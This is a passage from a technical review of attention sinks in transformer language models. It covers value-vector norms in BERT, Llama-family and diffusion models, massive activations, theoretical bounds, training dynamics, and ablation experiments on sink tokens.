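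Layer averages of the norms also leave open what individual heads do. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of sinks in a different class of language models, shows that a head approximates a no-op when the sum of its weighted norms over all tokens is small. In BERT, ordinary tokens contribute a good deal even in the layers where [SEP] dominates the attention map, so the averages do not fit heads that do nothing everywhere. They fit heads that do nothing at some positions and a lot at others, as head 8-10 seems to, but also heads that make a moderate update everywhere. Separating these cases requires comparing the length of the output at each position with that of the token's existing vector. An intervention is needed to show that BERT depends on the no-op. If it does, setting the [SEP] vector to zero should leave the predictions intact, and blocking attention to [SEP] should make them worse.

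### Special tokens or common words?

In a reconstruction of BERT's training data, Kobayashi and colleagues found that periods, commas, [SEP] and [CLS] rank 2nd, 3rd, 28th and 50th in frequency among roughly 30,000 vocabulary items. The vectors of these tokens might be short because the tokens are special or simply because they are common.

Kobayashi and colleagues averaged each token's norm and attention weight over all 144 heads and compared both with its frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word:

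| Tokens included | Frequency rank and norm of f(x) | Frequency rank and attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Without special tokens, periods and commas | 0.69 | 0.28 |

Rarer words thus have longer vectors, and the relationship is almost as strong when special tokens and punctuation are excluded. Short vectors are therefore largely a feature of common words in general. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this suits BERT's training tasks, because words such as "the" rarely help identify a hidden word or judge whether two passages belong together.

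Attention weights have almost no overall correlation with word frequency (0.06). Among ordinary words, rarer ones get somewhat more attention, but the special tokens and punctuation, which are common and heavily attended, cancel this tendency. [SEP] therefore differs from most common words, which also have short vectors, in its very high attention weight.

Frequency also can't explain why the norm of [SEP] tends to be smaller in heads that give it more weight, since [SEP] is equally common for every head. The correlations don't show whether [SEP] has a shorter vector than ordinary words of similar frequency. Testing that would require comparing it with words near rank 28 in the heads that attend to [SEP] most.

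The link with frequency may also depend on model size. In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues examined 32 encoders, including 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points. They measured the share that a token takes from other tokens, not the norm of f(x), so the study doesn't directly repeat the 2020 result. In BERT-base, common words took a larger share from their context, with a correlation of −0.54 between frequency rank and that share. The correlation averaged −0.36 over the 25 copies and was −0.71 in BERT-large. In four smaller versions, it was near zero or positive. They did not test RoBERTa because its training data were too hard to reconstruct for counting words.

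### Later measurements

Several later studies confirm the attention pattern, but fewer measure the vectors. *What are you sinking?* (2025) reports that in both BERT-base and XLM-RoBERTa-large, a larger multilingual encoder, attention concentrates on the opening token in early layers and on the closing token in later ones. *自己注意機構のアテンション重みが特定の種類のトークンに集中する現象と外れ値次元の関係* (丸田 and 松崎, 2024) also finds the shift from [CLS] to [SEP] to punctuation in BERT-base, using much shorter texts, and traces part of it to a few unusually large entries in the token vectors.

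In layer 6, for example, entry 381 adds between 18 and 45 on average to the product of query and key when the attended token is [SEP], depending on the head. For ordinary tokens it adds at most about 3. BERT divides the product by 8 before the softmax, so by these averages this entry multiplies the weight of [SEP] relative to an ordinary token by roughly 8 to 180. In layer 12, entry 180 has a similar effect for [SEP], periods and commas. These entries did not explain the attention to [CLS] in the early layers. The findings also concern only the attention weights, as 丸田 and 松崎 did not measure the length of the value vectors.

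Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, arrived at the same tokens while investigating why BERT has extreme values, which make a network hard to store in low-precision numbers. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another, more than 97 percent of the extreme values in layers 10 and 11 occurred at [SEP], periods and commas, and entry 180 had the most. They plotted the attention weights, the value vectors and their product for a related head. In some texts, nearly all the attention went to these delimiters, whose value vectors were small, so the head added almost nothing. In others, part of the attention went to ordinary tokens, and the head updated only some positions. The plots show a mixture of inactive and active positions that is lost in layer averages, but they cover only one head and a handful of texts.

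They found a weaker version of the pattern in a vision transformer. The heavily attended tokens were uninformative patches, often in the image background. Their values were distinctly smaller than those of other patches, but not as close to zero as in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues also saw short vectors at a heavily attended end-of-sentence token in their translation model. High attention to a token with a short vector is therefore not limited to BERT or to [SEP], though the size of the effect varies.

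Effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, gives a partly different picture. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, fine-tuned BERT-base on five GLUE tasks and applied Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier to both kinds of map. The share with simple vertical stripes fell on every task:

| Task | Raw attention | Effective attention |
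|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 27.9% | 11.5% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 31.8% | 13.0% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 27.9% | 5.1% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 17.6% | 14.6% |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 35.5% | 13.6% |

In the final layer, [SEP] and punctuation mostly lost their prominence, while nouns, verbs and pronouns became more prominent. The size of these changes calls for some caution. *On Identifiability in Transformers* reports an average of only 58 tokens per MRPC input, which is below the length at which effective attention starts to differ from raw attention. A drop of more than half on such short texts suggests that the calculation included padding, the filler tokens that bring short inputs up to a fixed length. Padding would give the method more ways to redistribute weight than the text alone would.

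[CLS] was the exception, with effective attention about as high as its raw attention, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues had found its contribution to be small. Sun and Marasović associate [SEP] with BERT's original training and [CLS] only with fine-tuning, but BERT's original training also used the [CLS] vector to judge whether two passages belonged together. Fine-tuning may still have changed [CLS], since the 2020 norms come from a model that had not been fine-tuned. Both results could also hold for the same model. If the [CLS] vector had a small norm but pointed in a direction the other tokens' vectors do not cover, its effective attention would stay close to its raw attention.

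## Measurements in generative language models: the first token and other sinks

In BERT, separators and punctuation marks draw most of the attention, and their value vectors tend to be short. Generative models usually have their main sink at the first token, whose value vector is also short on average in the models researchers have measured. Yet the same token often has by far the longest vector in the residual stream. Its value vector can still be short because each layer normalizes the stream before computing keys and values.

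### How short the value vectors are

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, use the term value-state drain for the unusually short value vector of a sink token. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." with a BOS token in front, and compared the norms of the value vectors across all layers and heads. They took the norms after the output projection, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT. The BOS token's vectors were much shorter on average than those of the other tokens.

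They also examined layer 24 of OLMo-7B, averaging over all its heads. OLMo has no BOS token, and both the first word and the full stops of the same prompt acted as sinks. Together these tokens received more than 90 percent of the attention, and their value vectors were far shorter than those of the other words. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues compared the first token with the mean of the other tokens, this time before the output projection, and found that its key and value vectors were both much shorter.

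Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) took broader measurements in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, covering every layer and head of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. For each head, they divided the norm of the first token's value vector by the median norm in that head. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 across the models. They describe the first token's value vector as 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one, although a ratio of 0.05 would mean 20 times shorter. The other tokens' norms cluster closely within each head, so the first token is a clear outlier.

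These norms were also measured before the output projection. Guo and colleagues' result suggests that the projection doesn't undo the drain in Llama-3.1-8B, but that result comes from one short prompt.

### A short vector can still make the largest contribution

Mudarisov and colleagues then multiplied each norm by its attention weight. For every position after the first, they recorded which token had the largest product, and classified each head by which token most often ranked first. This was the first token in about 60 percent of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51 percent in Gemma-7B. In the other three models, the largest group consisted of heads where it was neither the first token nor the one that the head was updating. These made up about 70 percent of heads in Llama-2-7B and a little over half in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B.

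So norm weighting often leaves the sink as the largest single contributor, even though its vector is short. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that the sink's value vector has a length of 0.1 and all the others have a length of 1:

| Attention to the sink | Sink's weighted norm | Other tokens' weighted norms, summed | Sink's share | Maximum length of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.50 | 9% | 0.55 |
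| 80% | 0.080 | 0.20 | 29% | 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.095 | 0.05 | 66% | 0.145 |
| 99% | 0.099 | 0.01 | 91% | 0.109 |

As the sink takes more attention, its share of the summed norms rises while the head's total output shrinks. A norm-weighted map drawn in percentages can therefore show a dark stripe in the heads closest to a no-op. Even in the first row, the sink outweighs any single word if the remaining attention is spread over a long text, as [SEP] can in BERT. Mudarisov and colleagues count how often the sink ranks first, which can happen even in a head that outputs almost nothing.

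### How a huge residual vector gives a small value vector

In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's residual vector is far longer than those of other tokens from about the second layer onwards. A few extreme entries, known as massive activations, account for nearly all of that length. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these entries through seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One or two early blocks add the extreme values. The middle blocks barely change them, because they typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same entries. Near the end, a few blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the extreme ones. In Llama-2-7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers creates the extreme values and the MLP in the 31st removes them.

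**Picking out the first token.** Since the first token attends only to itself, each head passes on a single value vector for it. Later tokens receive averages, and averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens the result. Peng and colleagues modelled this with value vectors of length 1 whose average cosine with one another is α². If pᵢ are the attention weights, the expected squared length of a head's output is

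α² + (1 − α²) Σᵢ pᵢ²

For the first token, the sum of squares is 1, so the expression is also 1. If a later token spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens and α² is 0.5, the expression falls to 0.55. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the norm of the first layer's attention output declined similarly, averaging 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at a position 64 tokens later.

An experiment by Li and colleagues, described by Peng and colleagues, supports this account. Preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens was enough to turn it into a sink. The token's identity matters much less. When Sun and colleagues put the tokens from each model's vocabulary in first position, between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of them developed massive activations.

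**Amplifying it.** The MLPs in these models multiply two projections of their input entry by entry, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For the entries that spike in Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues derived the approximation

yₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x)²

Here x is the normalized input to the MLP, yₖ is entry k of its output, and λₖ is a constant that is exceptionally large for these few entries. The direction s is nearly the same for all of them, so a token whose input points along s gets all the spikes together and in fixed proportions. For most tokens, s · x is close to zero, and so is yₖ. In Llama-3.1-8B, Peng and colleagues found that two layers are enough to give the first position a vector with a large norm and nearly the same direction in over 1,000 texts, even without a BOS token.

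Before each attention block, Llama rescales every token's vector to length √d, where d is the number of entries, so all tokens enter the heads with vectors of equal length. It also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, but this factor can be merged into the matrices that follow.

Suppose that d is 4,096 and an ordinary token's entries are all 0.5 or −0.5, while a sink has the same entries except for one of 1,000. Their lengths are 32 and about 1,000. After normalization, both have a length of 64, but the ordinary token's entries are 1 or −1, while the sink has one entry of about 64 and 4,095 entries of about 0.03 in size. The spike therefore shrinks the sink's other entries almost to nothing and gives it no extra length inside the head. Because the spikes keep fixed proportions, different sink tokens end up with nearly the same normalized vector. Sun and colleagues measured cosines close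 to 1 between such tokens in Llama-2-7B, although their vectors had differed before the spike.

**Computing the value.** The sink's value vector now depends almost entirely on the few rows of the value matrix that multiply the spiked entries. In the example, it is roughly 64 times a single row. If the rows typically have a length of 0.1 and point in unrelated directions, an ordinary token's value vector has a length of about 6.4. If the row for the spiked entry has a length of 0.01, the sink's value vector has a length of about 0.64, a tenth of the ordinary token's.

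The key matrix has a separate row for the spiked entry, which training can adjust independently. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama-3-8B is short but makes a small angle with the queries of other tokens, which is enough for a high score. For example, in a head whose keys have 128 entries, a query of length 20 and a sink key of length 5 with a cosine of 0.9 have a dot product of 90. An ordinary key of length 20 with a cosine of 0.05 gives 20. Dividing by √128 leaves scores of about 8.0 and 1.8, so the sink receives nearly 500 times the weight of the ordinary token. Sun and colleagues found no such advantage in heads whose queries lie no closer to the sink's key than to other keys, and the same token is not a sink in those heads.

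This explains how a huge residual vector can coexist with a tiny value vector, but not why the value vector is tiny. A long row in the value matrix would give every attending token the same long vector, and training determines which of the two a head ends up with. Either way, the input is nearly constant, so it can carry little information about the particular text. That counts against the informative-token reading of these sinks, at least in the layers between the creation and removal of the spike, but fits both the no-op and shared-vector readings. Zero is also a more natural baseline here than in BERT, because neither Llama's normalization nor its value projection adds a constant.

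Massive activations are one route to a sink, and models can manage without them. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and counted heads with sinks by Gu and colleagues' method:

| Change to the model or its training | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
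| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| A bounded function applied to each entry in place of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Tripling the size of the spike did not produce more sinks, which makes sense if normalization discards the spike's size once the spike dominates the vector. Models with much smaller spikes had at least as many sinks and predicted text slightly better. A long residual vector is therefore a poor test for a sink, and it does not indicate how long the value vector is.

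### When the first position is not enough

Mistral-7B is an exception to the positional account. When Peng and colleagues removed its BOS token, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell from 87 to 2 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 94 to 89 percent, and the whole drop occurred in the first two layers. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding attention window, which keeps later tokens in long texts from attending to the first one, so the model learned to rely on the BOS token itself. Despite losing most of these sinks, Mistral had a slightly lower prediction error without the BOS token on texts of up to 64 tokens (2.39 against 2.44).

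GPT-2 instead marks each position in the text with a learned vector. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for the first and fifth positions in GPT2-XL, 58 percent of heads had a sink at the fifth position and only 1 percent had one at the first. They also gave several models a single repeated token. In the Llama and Mistral models, which have no such position vectors, every copy then has the same residual vector, including the massive activations. Attention spread across the copies and no head had a sink at the first position, whereas 62 percent of GPT2-XL's heads still did. The Llama and Mistral result shows that a token with massive activations can compete for attention at any position.

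Delimiters such as full stops and line breaks do this in ordinary text. Sun and colleagues report that delimiter vectors are unusually large after normalization in the early layers, which makes the delimiter attend mainly to itself in several heads. Like the first token, it then takes in almost nothing from other tokens, and the same MLPs amplify it. After that, its normalized vector is nearly identical to the first token's, so its value vectors should be nearly identical too. The short value vectors of full stops in layer 24 of OLMo agree with this prediction, though Sun and colleagues identified the mechanism in other models.

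The evidence is thinner for common words. Gu and colleagues cite reports that sinks also occur at words with little meaning, in no fixed position and at different words in different models, but their own measurements are of the first token. In BERT, frequent words had shorter vectors whether or not they drew much attention. The studies of generative models compare sinks with other tokens in general, not with equally common words, so they cannot separate the effect of being a sink from the effect of being frequent. The two are easier to separate at position zero, because almost any word placed there develops a spike, however rare it is. Sun and colleagues found that the few exceptions were mostly characters from little-used scripts, whose vectors had hardly changed since the start of training.

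### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of mask tokens and fills them in over many steps, predicting all the masked positions in parallel. It has no causal mask, so no position is limited to attending only to itself. Attention sinks still form, often at mask tokens, and they move as the model fills in the text.

*One Token Is Enough* reports value norms for two such models as they solved maths and programming problems, using 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 normal tokens. In LLaDA, the mean norm was 2.36 at sinks and 7.60 elsewhere. In Dream, it was 3.15 at sinks and 7.79 elsewhere. The sinks' vectors were about 3.2 and 2.5 times shorter, a smaller difference than in most of the generative models above. The norms were measured before the output projection and averaged over all the heads of a layer, so a few heads with long sink values could go unnoticed.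 Still, the result shows that a sink can have a short value vector even when it isn't fixed at the start of the text.

The same study added a dedicated sink token to two smaller diffusion models, built from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The token could attend only to itself, but all other tokens could attend to it. It received a large share of the attention in the middle layers, where its value vector was much shorter than average. This pattern did not hold in the first few layers or the last ones.

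### Sinks with large values

The attention computation doesn't force a sink's value vector to be short, and some sinks may strongly affect the output. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) came to this possibility in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* while trying to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. For each head, their detector takes the tokens that receive the most attention on average from later positions and feeds only those averages into a simple classifier. It outperformed six other attention-based detectors in 23 of the 28 combinations of four models and seven datasets.

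Binkowski and colleagues argue that the useful signal comes from "computationally active" sinks, whose value vectors are long enough to dominate a head's output. To test this, they compared the length of the attention output in hallucinated and correct answers from Llama-3.2-3B, at tokens the detector relied on. On both maths problems and factual questions, the difference in length peaked in the middle layers that mattered most to the detector. In some other layers, the size of the difference did not match the layer's importance to the detector, and the researchers caution that the association does not establish a cause.

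The evidence that sinks have long value vectors is indirect, because the comparison uses the length of a head's output. That output can also grow when attention moves from a sink with a short vector to ordinary tokens, which is nearly the opposite explanation.

It is also unclear how many of the detector's tokens are sinks in the usual sense. The top-ranked token is almost always in the prompt and is typically the BOS token, but from the third rank on, the tokens come increasingly from the generated answer, especially in maths problems. The score of a token near the end of an answer is averaged over few later positions, so ordinary attention between neighbours can make it high. These lower-ranked tokens matter to the result because the detector improved markedly when it used two to five tokens per head.

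A direct test would look for heads where a sink has both a large attention weight and a value vector of ordinary length. If such a head gave 80 percent of its attention to the sink, it would add nearly the same substantial vector at every position. Mudarisov and colleagues' ratios do not rule out such heads, because half of the heads in each model lie above the median.

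## Why training can produce tokens with high attention and small values

According to the no-op interpretation, heavily attended tokens have short value vectors because heads sometimes need to add nothing. A proof shows what the attention sink in such a head must look like, and small training experiments show how gradient descent produces one.

### What a near-zero output implies about the sink

Suppose a head gives a sink s at least 1 − ε of its attention when it updates token i, and that the head's output there has a norm of at most δ. Let V be the norm of the longest transformed value vector. Fesser and colleagues prove that

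‖f(x_s)‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

The sink's term, a(i, s) f(x_s), equals the output minus the terms of all the other tokens. The output has length at most δ, and the other terms together have length at most εV, so the sink's term has length at most δ + εV. Its weight a(i, s) is at least 1 − ε, so f(x_s) has length at most (δ + εV)/(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and V = 1, the sink's vector can be at most 0.15 / 0.9, or about 0.17, long. If the sink receives 99 percent of the attention, the limit falls to 0.06. If it receives only half, the limit is 1.1, which is greater than V. The bound therefore doesn't restrict the vector's length in many of the heads that pass Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3.

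A head can produce a large output even when its sink has a short vector. A sink with 90 percent of the attention and a vector of length 0.17 contributes 0.15, and the other tokens can add up to 0.10 in the same direction. The output could then have length 0.25, five times the δ of the example. Even a short output may matter to the model, because later layers may be sensitive to its direction.

*Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proves a companion result that gives a lower bound on the attention weight. Suppose one token's value vector has length at most c₀, while the others are well separated from zero, for example because each extends at least c₁ along a common direction. If the output has length at most δ, and δ is smaller than c₁, the token with the short value vector must receive at least (c₁ − δ) / (c₀ + c₁) of the attention. With c₀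 = 0.1, c₁ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this minimum is about 86 percent.

The common direction matters because it keeps the vectors from canceling out. Without it, a head could get a small output by spreading its attention widely, though only late in a long text. For example, 400 vectors of length 1, all at right angles, average to a vector of length 0.05. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, prove that, under conditions they checked in pretrained language models, a head switches its output off for some tokens if and only if some tokens attend solely to the first one. Softmax can approach this limit but never reach it.

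*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* shows that a head can't avoid the problem by having short value vectors for every token if it must produce a substantial output at other positions. In the paper's task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero at all other positions, called resting positions here. If the head put a tenth of its attention on an ordinary token at a resting position, that token's value vector would have to be almost zero. But the head uses the same vector at the trigger, where the correct average depends on it. The attention must therefore go to BOS, whose content doesn't affect the correct output. As the worst-case error of a one-layer model approaches zero, the weight on BOS approaches 1 at every resting position. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees this in only one layer and at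 one position. Súkeník and colleagues object that the proof relies on a strong assumption, which their own proof doesn't need, that any pair of tokens likely to occur somewhere in a sequence is also likely to occur directly after BOS.

### A head that must sometimes do nothing

These theorems describe what a successful head must look like. To test whether training produces such a head, Fesser and colleagues trained a single head, with no MLP, on sequences of 32 tokens, each a random vector with 64 entries. A fixed direction flags about half the tokens. The head must output zero for flagged tokens and copy the rest, so a head that always outputs zero fails. In the runs they tested, training produced a sink with a value norm close to zero, and never spread attention across tokens whose contributions cancel.

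They then varied the share of flagged tokens from 10 to 90 percent. The sink formed fastest when the share was near 50 percent and more slowly at the extremes. A weaker sink also formed when the target for flagged tokens was a scaled-down copy instead of zero.

In a variant of the task, the target is the residual stream after the head has added its output. Some tokens must stay unchanged, so the head should add nothing to them. Others must become zero, so the head has to add their negative. The first token is the same in every sequence and doesn't count towards the error. After training, the tokens that should stay unchanged put 99.3 percent of their attention on the first token, and the others put 1.2 percent on it. The first token's transformed value vector had an average norm of 0.063, against 7.872 for ordinary tokens. At those averages, the head's output for a token that should stay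 unchanged has a norm of at most about 0.12.

Fesser and colleagues then altered the trained head:

| Change | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Remove attention to the sink and rescale the rest | 0.144 |

The third row shows that the attention weight on the sink is large enough to produce a large update, and that the sink adds almost nothing only because its vector is close to zero. The last row confirms, for this small head, that moving attention from the sink to ordinary tokens does harm, a prediction that the small gradients for [SEP] in BERT could not test.

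The task directly rewards an output of zero and includes a token that has no other use. It therefore shows that gradient descent produces a null token when a head needs one, but it doesn't show how often heads in a language model need one.

### The same stripe with values of ordinary size

Fesser and colleagues' broadcast task requires a sink that carries information. The model has two layers, each with one head and an MLP. In each sequence, the source is the token that points furthest along a fixed direction, and the model must add a rotated copy of the source to every token. Training again produced a vertical stripe in the attention map, but at the source, so its position varied between sequences. The source's value vector had a norm of about 5.5, similar to those of the other tokens.

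When one token s receives nearly all the attention, the update at every position i is roughly a(i, s) f(x_s), a multiple of a single vector. Stable rank measures how close a set of updates comes to this. It is the sum of the squared singular values of the update matrix divided by the largest squared singular value, and it equals 1 when all the rows are multiples of one vector. It was about 1 in the broadcasting layer. Stable rank doesn't measure the size of the updates, so the norm is needed too. A head that puts almost all its attention on one very short vector can also produce a nearly rank-one update, but the update is tiny.

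Sinks with ordinary value norms can contribute in different ways. In the model that Fesser and colleagues used for interventions, both layers gave the source more than 90 percent of the attention. The researchers replaced the source's value vector with the one from another sequence's source, then measured the error against the correct output for that other source. In the second layer, the swap cut the error from 1.91 to 0.23, so this vector carried the content that the model passed on. In the first layer, the swap cut the error only from 1.91 to 1.87. But setting the first layer's source value to zero raised the error on the original task from 0.05 to 4.37, so the computation depended on the first sink even though that sink didn't directly carry the content that reached the output.

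### How attention and value change together during training

In Fesser and colleagues' no-op task, the training target requires the head to output zero. Guo and colleagues built a next-token prediction task, Bigram-Backcopy, in which no target specifies the head's output. The vocabulary has 64 characters. After most characters, the next one is drawn using fixed probabilities that depend only on the current character and were estimated from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character copies the one before the trigger. After "at", for example, the next character is "a".

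In a one-layer transformer with one head and one MLP, the MLP handles the ordinary transitions, which depend only on the current character. The head handles copying after trigger characters, which requires information from another position. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the head, predictions after triggers became worse than random guessing, while all others stayed as good as before. At non-trigger characters, the head attends mainly to BOS, whose value vector is the shortest in the sequence.

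To analyse how this develops, they assumed that the MLP has already learned the ordinary transitions and that the head has learned which positions to copy from. At a non-trigger position with n ordinary tokens in view, let the sink have a score of α and all the others a score of 0. If β is the sink's value vector and u is the sum of the other tokens' value vectors, the head's output is

h = (e^α β + u) / (e^α + n)

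In this simplified model, vectors have one entry per character, and the prediction is softmax(log p + h), where log p is the MLP's output and h is the head's. The MLP's output is already correct, so adding h makes the prediction worse unless all the entries of h are equal, because softmax ignores a constant added to every entry.

Suppose first that β has equal entries and is therefore harmless. The error then comes from u / (e^α + n), which is about e^(−α) u when α is large. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the excess loss is about C e^(−2α) for some constant C. Gradient descent raises α at the rate at which this falls:

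dα/dt ≈ 2C e^(−2α), which gives α ≈ ½ log t + constant

The score keeps growing throughout training, but more and more slowly. The attention left for ordinary tokens shrinks roughly as 1/√t, where t is training time, so training for a hundred times as long cuts it to about a tenth.

If α is large and fixed, h is almost equal to β. Differences between the entries of β then distort the prediction, so training removes them. Training does not change their average, because adding the same amount to every entry has no effect on the loss. If β starts out random, this shrinks it to about 1/√64, or one eighth, of its initial length.

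Guo and colleagues propose that high attention and harmless values reinforce each other. A sink that does no harm attracts more attention, and more attention makes any harmful part of its value vector more damaging, so training removes that part too. In their theory, the value vector β goes to a vector that has no effect on the prediction, which in this task is short but not zero. In a large network, other vectors can also be harmless, such as a constant that a later component subtracts, so the argument supports a harmless value vector more strongly than a short one.

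The theory also permits an ending without a sink. The loss reaches its minimum whenever

β = c·**1** − e^(−α) u

where **1** is the vector of ones and c is any number. With a small α, the sink gets little attention and its value vector cancels what the other tokens contribute. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this but report that trained models tend to end with a fairly large α. The likely reason is that their equations treat u as fixed. In real sequences the preceding characters vary, and one fixed β cannot cancel every possible u, whereas a large α suppresses them all.

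The full one-layer transformer behaved much as the equations predict. Its errors on both kinds of prediction were close to zero after about 1,000 steps, but attention to BOS kept rising and the norm of BOS's value vector kept falling. The gap between BOS's attention score and those of the other tokens grew roughly logarithmically from step 1,000 to step 10,000, then grew faster before levelling off around step 100,000. Massive activations, which are enormous residual vectors, appeared only in versions with at least three layers, so a token can have high attention and a small value vector without them.

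*Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (2025) describes the same cycle through the gradient that reaches the sink's value vector. Each position passes back its own gradient g(i), scaled by its attention weight:

∂L/∂f(x_s) = Σᵢ a(i, s) g(i)

If 100 positions each give the sink 90 percent of their attention, these weights sum to 90, and the other tokens share the remaining 10, or about 0.1 each. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracked this amplification of the sink's gradient during training and found that it develops in the same middle-to-late layers as the first-token sink. Amplification explains why a sink's value vector can change quickly, but not why it should shrink. If a shared vector lowered the loss, as in the broadcast task, the same amplification would make the sink's value vector longer.

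Guo and colleagues expect the cycle in a language model's attention head if the model predicts well without the head in some contexts but the head must use the value vectors of ordinary tokens in others. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that fits both conditions. It responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS has the shortest.

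In saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, attention to the sinks in layer 24 rose quickly at the start of training and then levelled off. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the sinks' value vectors shrank while their score advantage kept growing. Guo and colleagues consider it inconclusive whether this growth was logarithmic. The timing fits mutual reinforcement, but it comes from one layer and one short prompt, and the two changes could occur together without driving each other.

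### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues give a different reason for sinks. Every attention step replaces part of a token's representation with an average over other tokens, and repeated averaging shrinks the differences between them. If two tokens start at 0 and 8 and each takes a quarter of its new value from the other, they move to 2 and 6, then to 3 and 5. Over many layers and long texts, this can make tokens nearly indistinguishable. A sink slows the averaging by drawing attention away from the other tokens.

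They formalize this by asking how much token j's final vector changes when token i's initial vector changes slightly. For a model with L layers, they prove that

sensitivity of j to i ≤ C^L × Σ (ā₁ ā₂ ⋯ ā_L)

The sum covers every route information can take from i to j, with one step per layer. Each ā is the attention weight for one step, summed over the heads, plus an extra amount when the route stays at the same token, because the residual stream carries the token forward. The constant C accounts for the sizes of the weight matrices and the MLPs. If a sink takes 90 percent of the attention in every head, only 10 percent is left at each step for routes between ordinary tokens. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change its queries and keys.

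This bound does not depend on the sink's value norm. The argument relies on the sink's vector staying the same when other tokens change. In a generative model, the first token meets this condition whatever the length of its vector, because it attends only to itself. In a related result, Fesser and colleagues prove that if every position gives the sink the same weight and attends to nothing else, all positions receive the same vector, so the distances between tokens do not change.

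Adding the same long vector to every token can still make the tokens more alike by other measures. For example, adding (10, 10) to two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves them the same distance apart, but raises the cosine of the angle between them from 0 to 0.995. The next normalization step then shrinks both vectors and the difference between them. A short value vector avoids this. The case for a short value vector is stronger in BERT, because [SEP] can attend to the whole text, and a long [SEP] vector could carry information from any token to all the others. Barbero and colleagues say that attention to BOS bypasses mixing in Gemma 7B because BOS values have a low norm. The over-mixing account is thus compatible with the no-op interpretation but does not imply it.

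Their evidence concerns attention more than values. In Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare had effects that spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when BOS was removed. But some of the extra spread may have occurred because the model no longer worked normally without BOS. In a small model they trained with BOS always in first place, deleting it removed nearly all the sinks and raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56, and Gemma may depend on BOS in a similar way.

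They also predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Among models with 120 million parameters, those trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer sequences had many, although their prediction errors were similar. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give BOS more than 80 percent of their attention rises from 46 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion. The no-op interpretation could also explain the Llama trend. The largest model has 16,128 heads, almost 16 times as many as the smallest, and if more heads mean narrower functions, each head's function will apply less often.

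Súkeník and colleagues tested the premise that widely spread attention makes tokens more similar. They found that more even attention did so in most heads of the trained models they measured. In principle it need not, because a head's value and output matrices can push tokens apart faster than averaging draws them together.

Súkeník and colleagues also point out that a head can avoid mixing information between tokens without a sink. If each token attends only to itself, which shows up as a diagonal in the attention map, the head can still make a useful update, much as an MLP does. Such heads are common in trained models. Because both patterns limit mixing, the need to limit it doesn't by itself explain why sinks outnumber diagonals. Súkeník and colleagues' explanation is that, across a wide range of settings, a head needs smaller weights to produce a sink than a diagonal, and training usually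 penalizes large weights.

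## What happens when sink values or whole heads are switched off

A short value vector limits what a sink can add to its head's output, but later layers may still depend on the little it adds. To find out, researchers change the sink's vector, or the attention that multiplies it, and measure what happens to the model. Suppose a head gives a sink s the attention weight a, and let r be the weighted sum of all the other tokens' vectors. The head's output is

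o = a f(x_s) + r

Experimenters alter this sum in three main ways:

| Change | New output |
|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | r |
| Replace the sink's value with another vector g | a g + r |
| Block attention to the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to 1 | r / (1 − a) |

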